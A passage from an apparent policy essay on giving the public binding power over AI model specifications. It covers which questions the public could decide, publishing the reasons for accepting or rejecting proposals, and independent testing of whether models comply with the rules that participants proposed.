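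The framework rates decisions in a particular area, so a company can give the public more power over some areas than others. For example, it could keep sole control of the rules on biological weapons and let a public process decide how its model discusses religion. The framework also considers the quality of the process, such as whether participants are representative and well informed. This matters because a binding vote by a captured panel would be worse than no vote.

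OpenAI's study belongs near the bottom of the scale because participants gave advice and the company decided. Collective Constitutional AI gave its participants more power over the research model, but their input was also only advice for the version of Claude that people use.

I doubt any company will reach the top level soon, and it isn't obvious that one should, because the panels so far have been small and English-speaking. But companies could move up from their current level.

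To make public input binding, a company would first have to say which questions the public can decide. Much as a participatory budget reserves money, the company could reserve some of the model's defaults, such as how it handles moral disagreements when the user hasn't stated a preference. Hard safety rules and legal duties would be excluded. The company would promise in advance to adopt any rule that won enough support, except on grounds it had listed beforehand. It would also need a deadline. Someone independent would have to rule on whether a refusal met those grounds, because otherwise the company could cite "safety" to reject any rule.

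A binding promise also makes it more important to show participants the final rule before they vote. Otherwise the company could keep its promise by adopting wording that participants had understood differently.

Publishing reasons is the easiest of the three, and OpenAI has already done some of it. A full version would list every proposal that reached internal review, how many participants supported it, what the company decided and which objection applied. If a proposal was rejected because it could enable mass manipulation, the company could describe the risk without explaining how to exploit it. For each change it made, the company should also say whether it had already been planning to make it.

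Chan wants developers to report how well their models follow each part of their specification, before and after release, and to publish serious violations. An outside group could keep a list linking each public proposal to the sentence it produced in the specification and to a set of tests. The group would need to run those tests on the old model and the new one, then repeat them with every major release. Some of the tests should stay secret so the company can't train the model to pass them.

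Chan points out that companies under pressure to report good results could write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones. A rule such as "be respectful of different cultures" would be almost impossible to fail. It could also be hard to tell whether the difference between 95% and 98% compliance matters. Testers should therefore publish examples of failures as well as scores, so that the people who proposed a rule can judge for themselves.

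Companies should start by explaining their decisions on public proposals and tracking what happens to each one, because a binding promise means little if nobody can tell whether the company kept it. They can do both without giving up control of their models. OpenAI could do this for its 2025 study with fairly little work by publishing the level of support for each proposal, labeling the sentences that came from participants, and testing its current models on those sentences.
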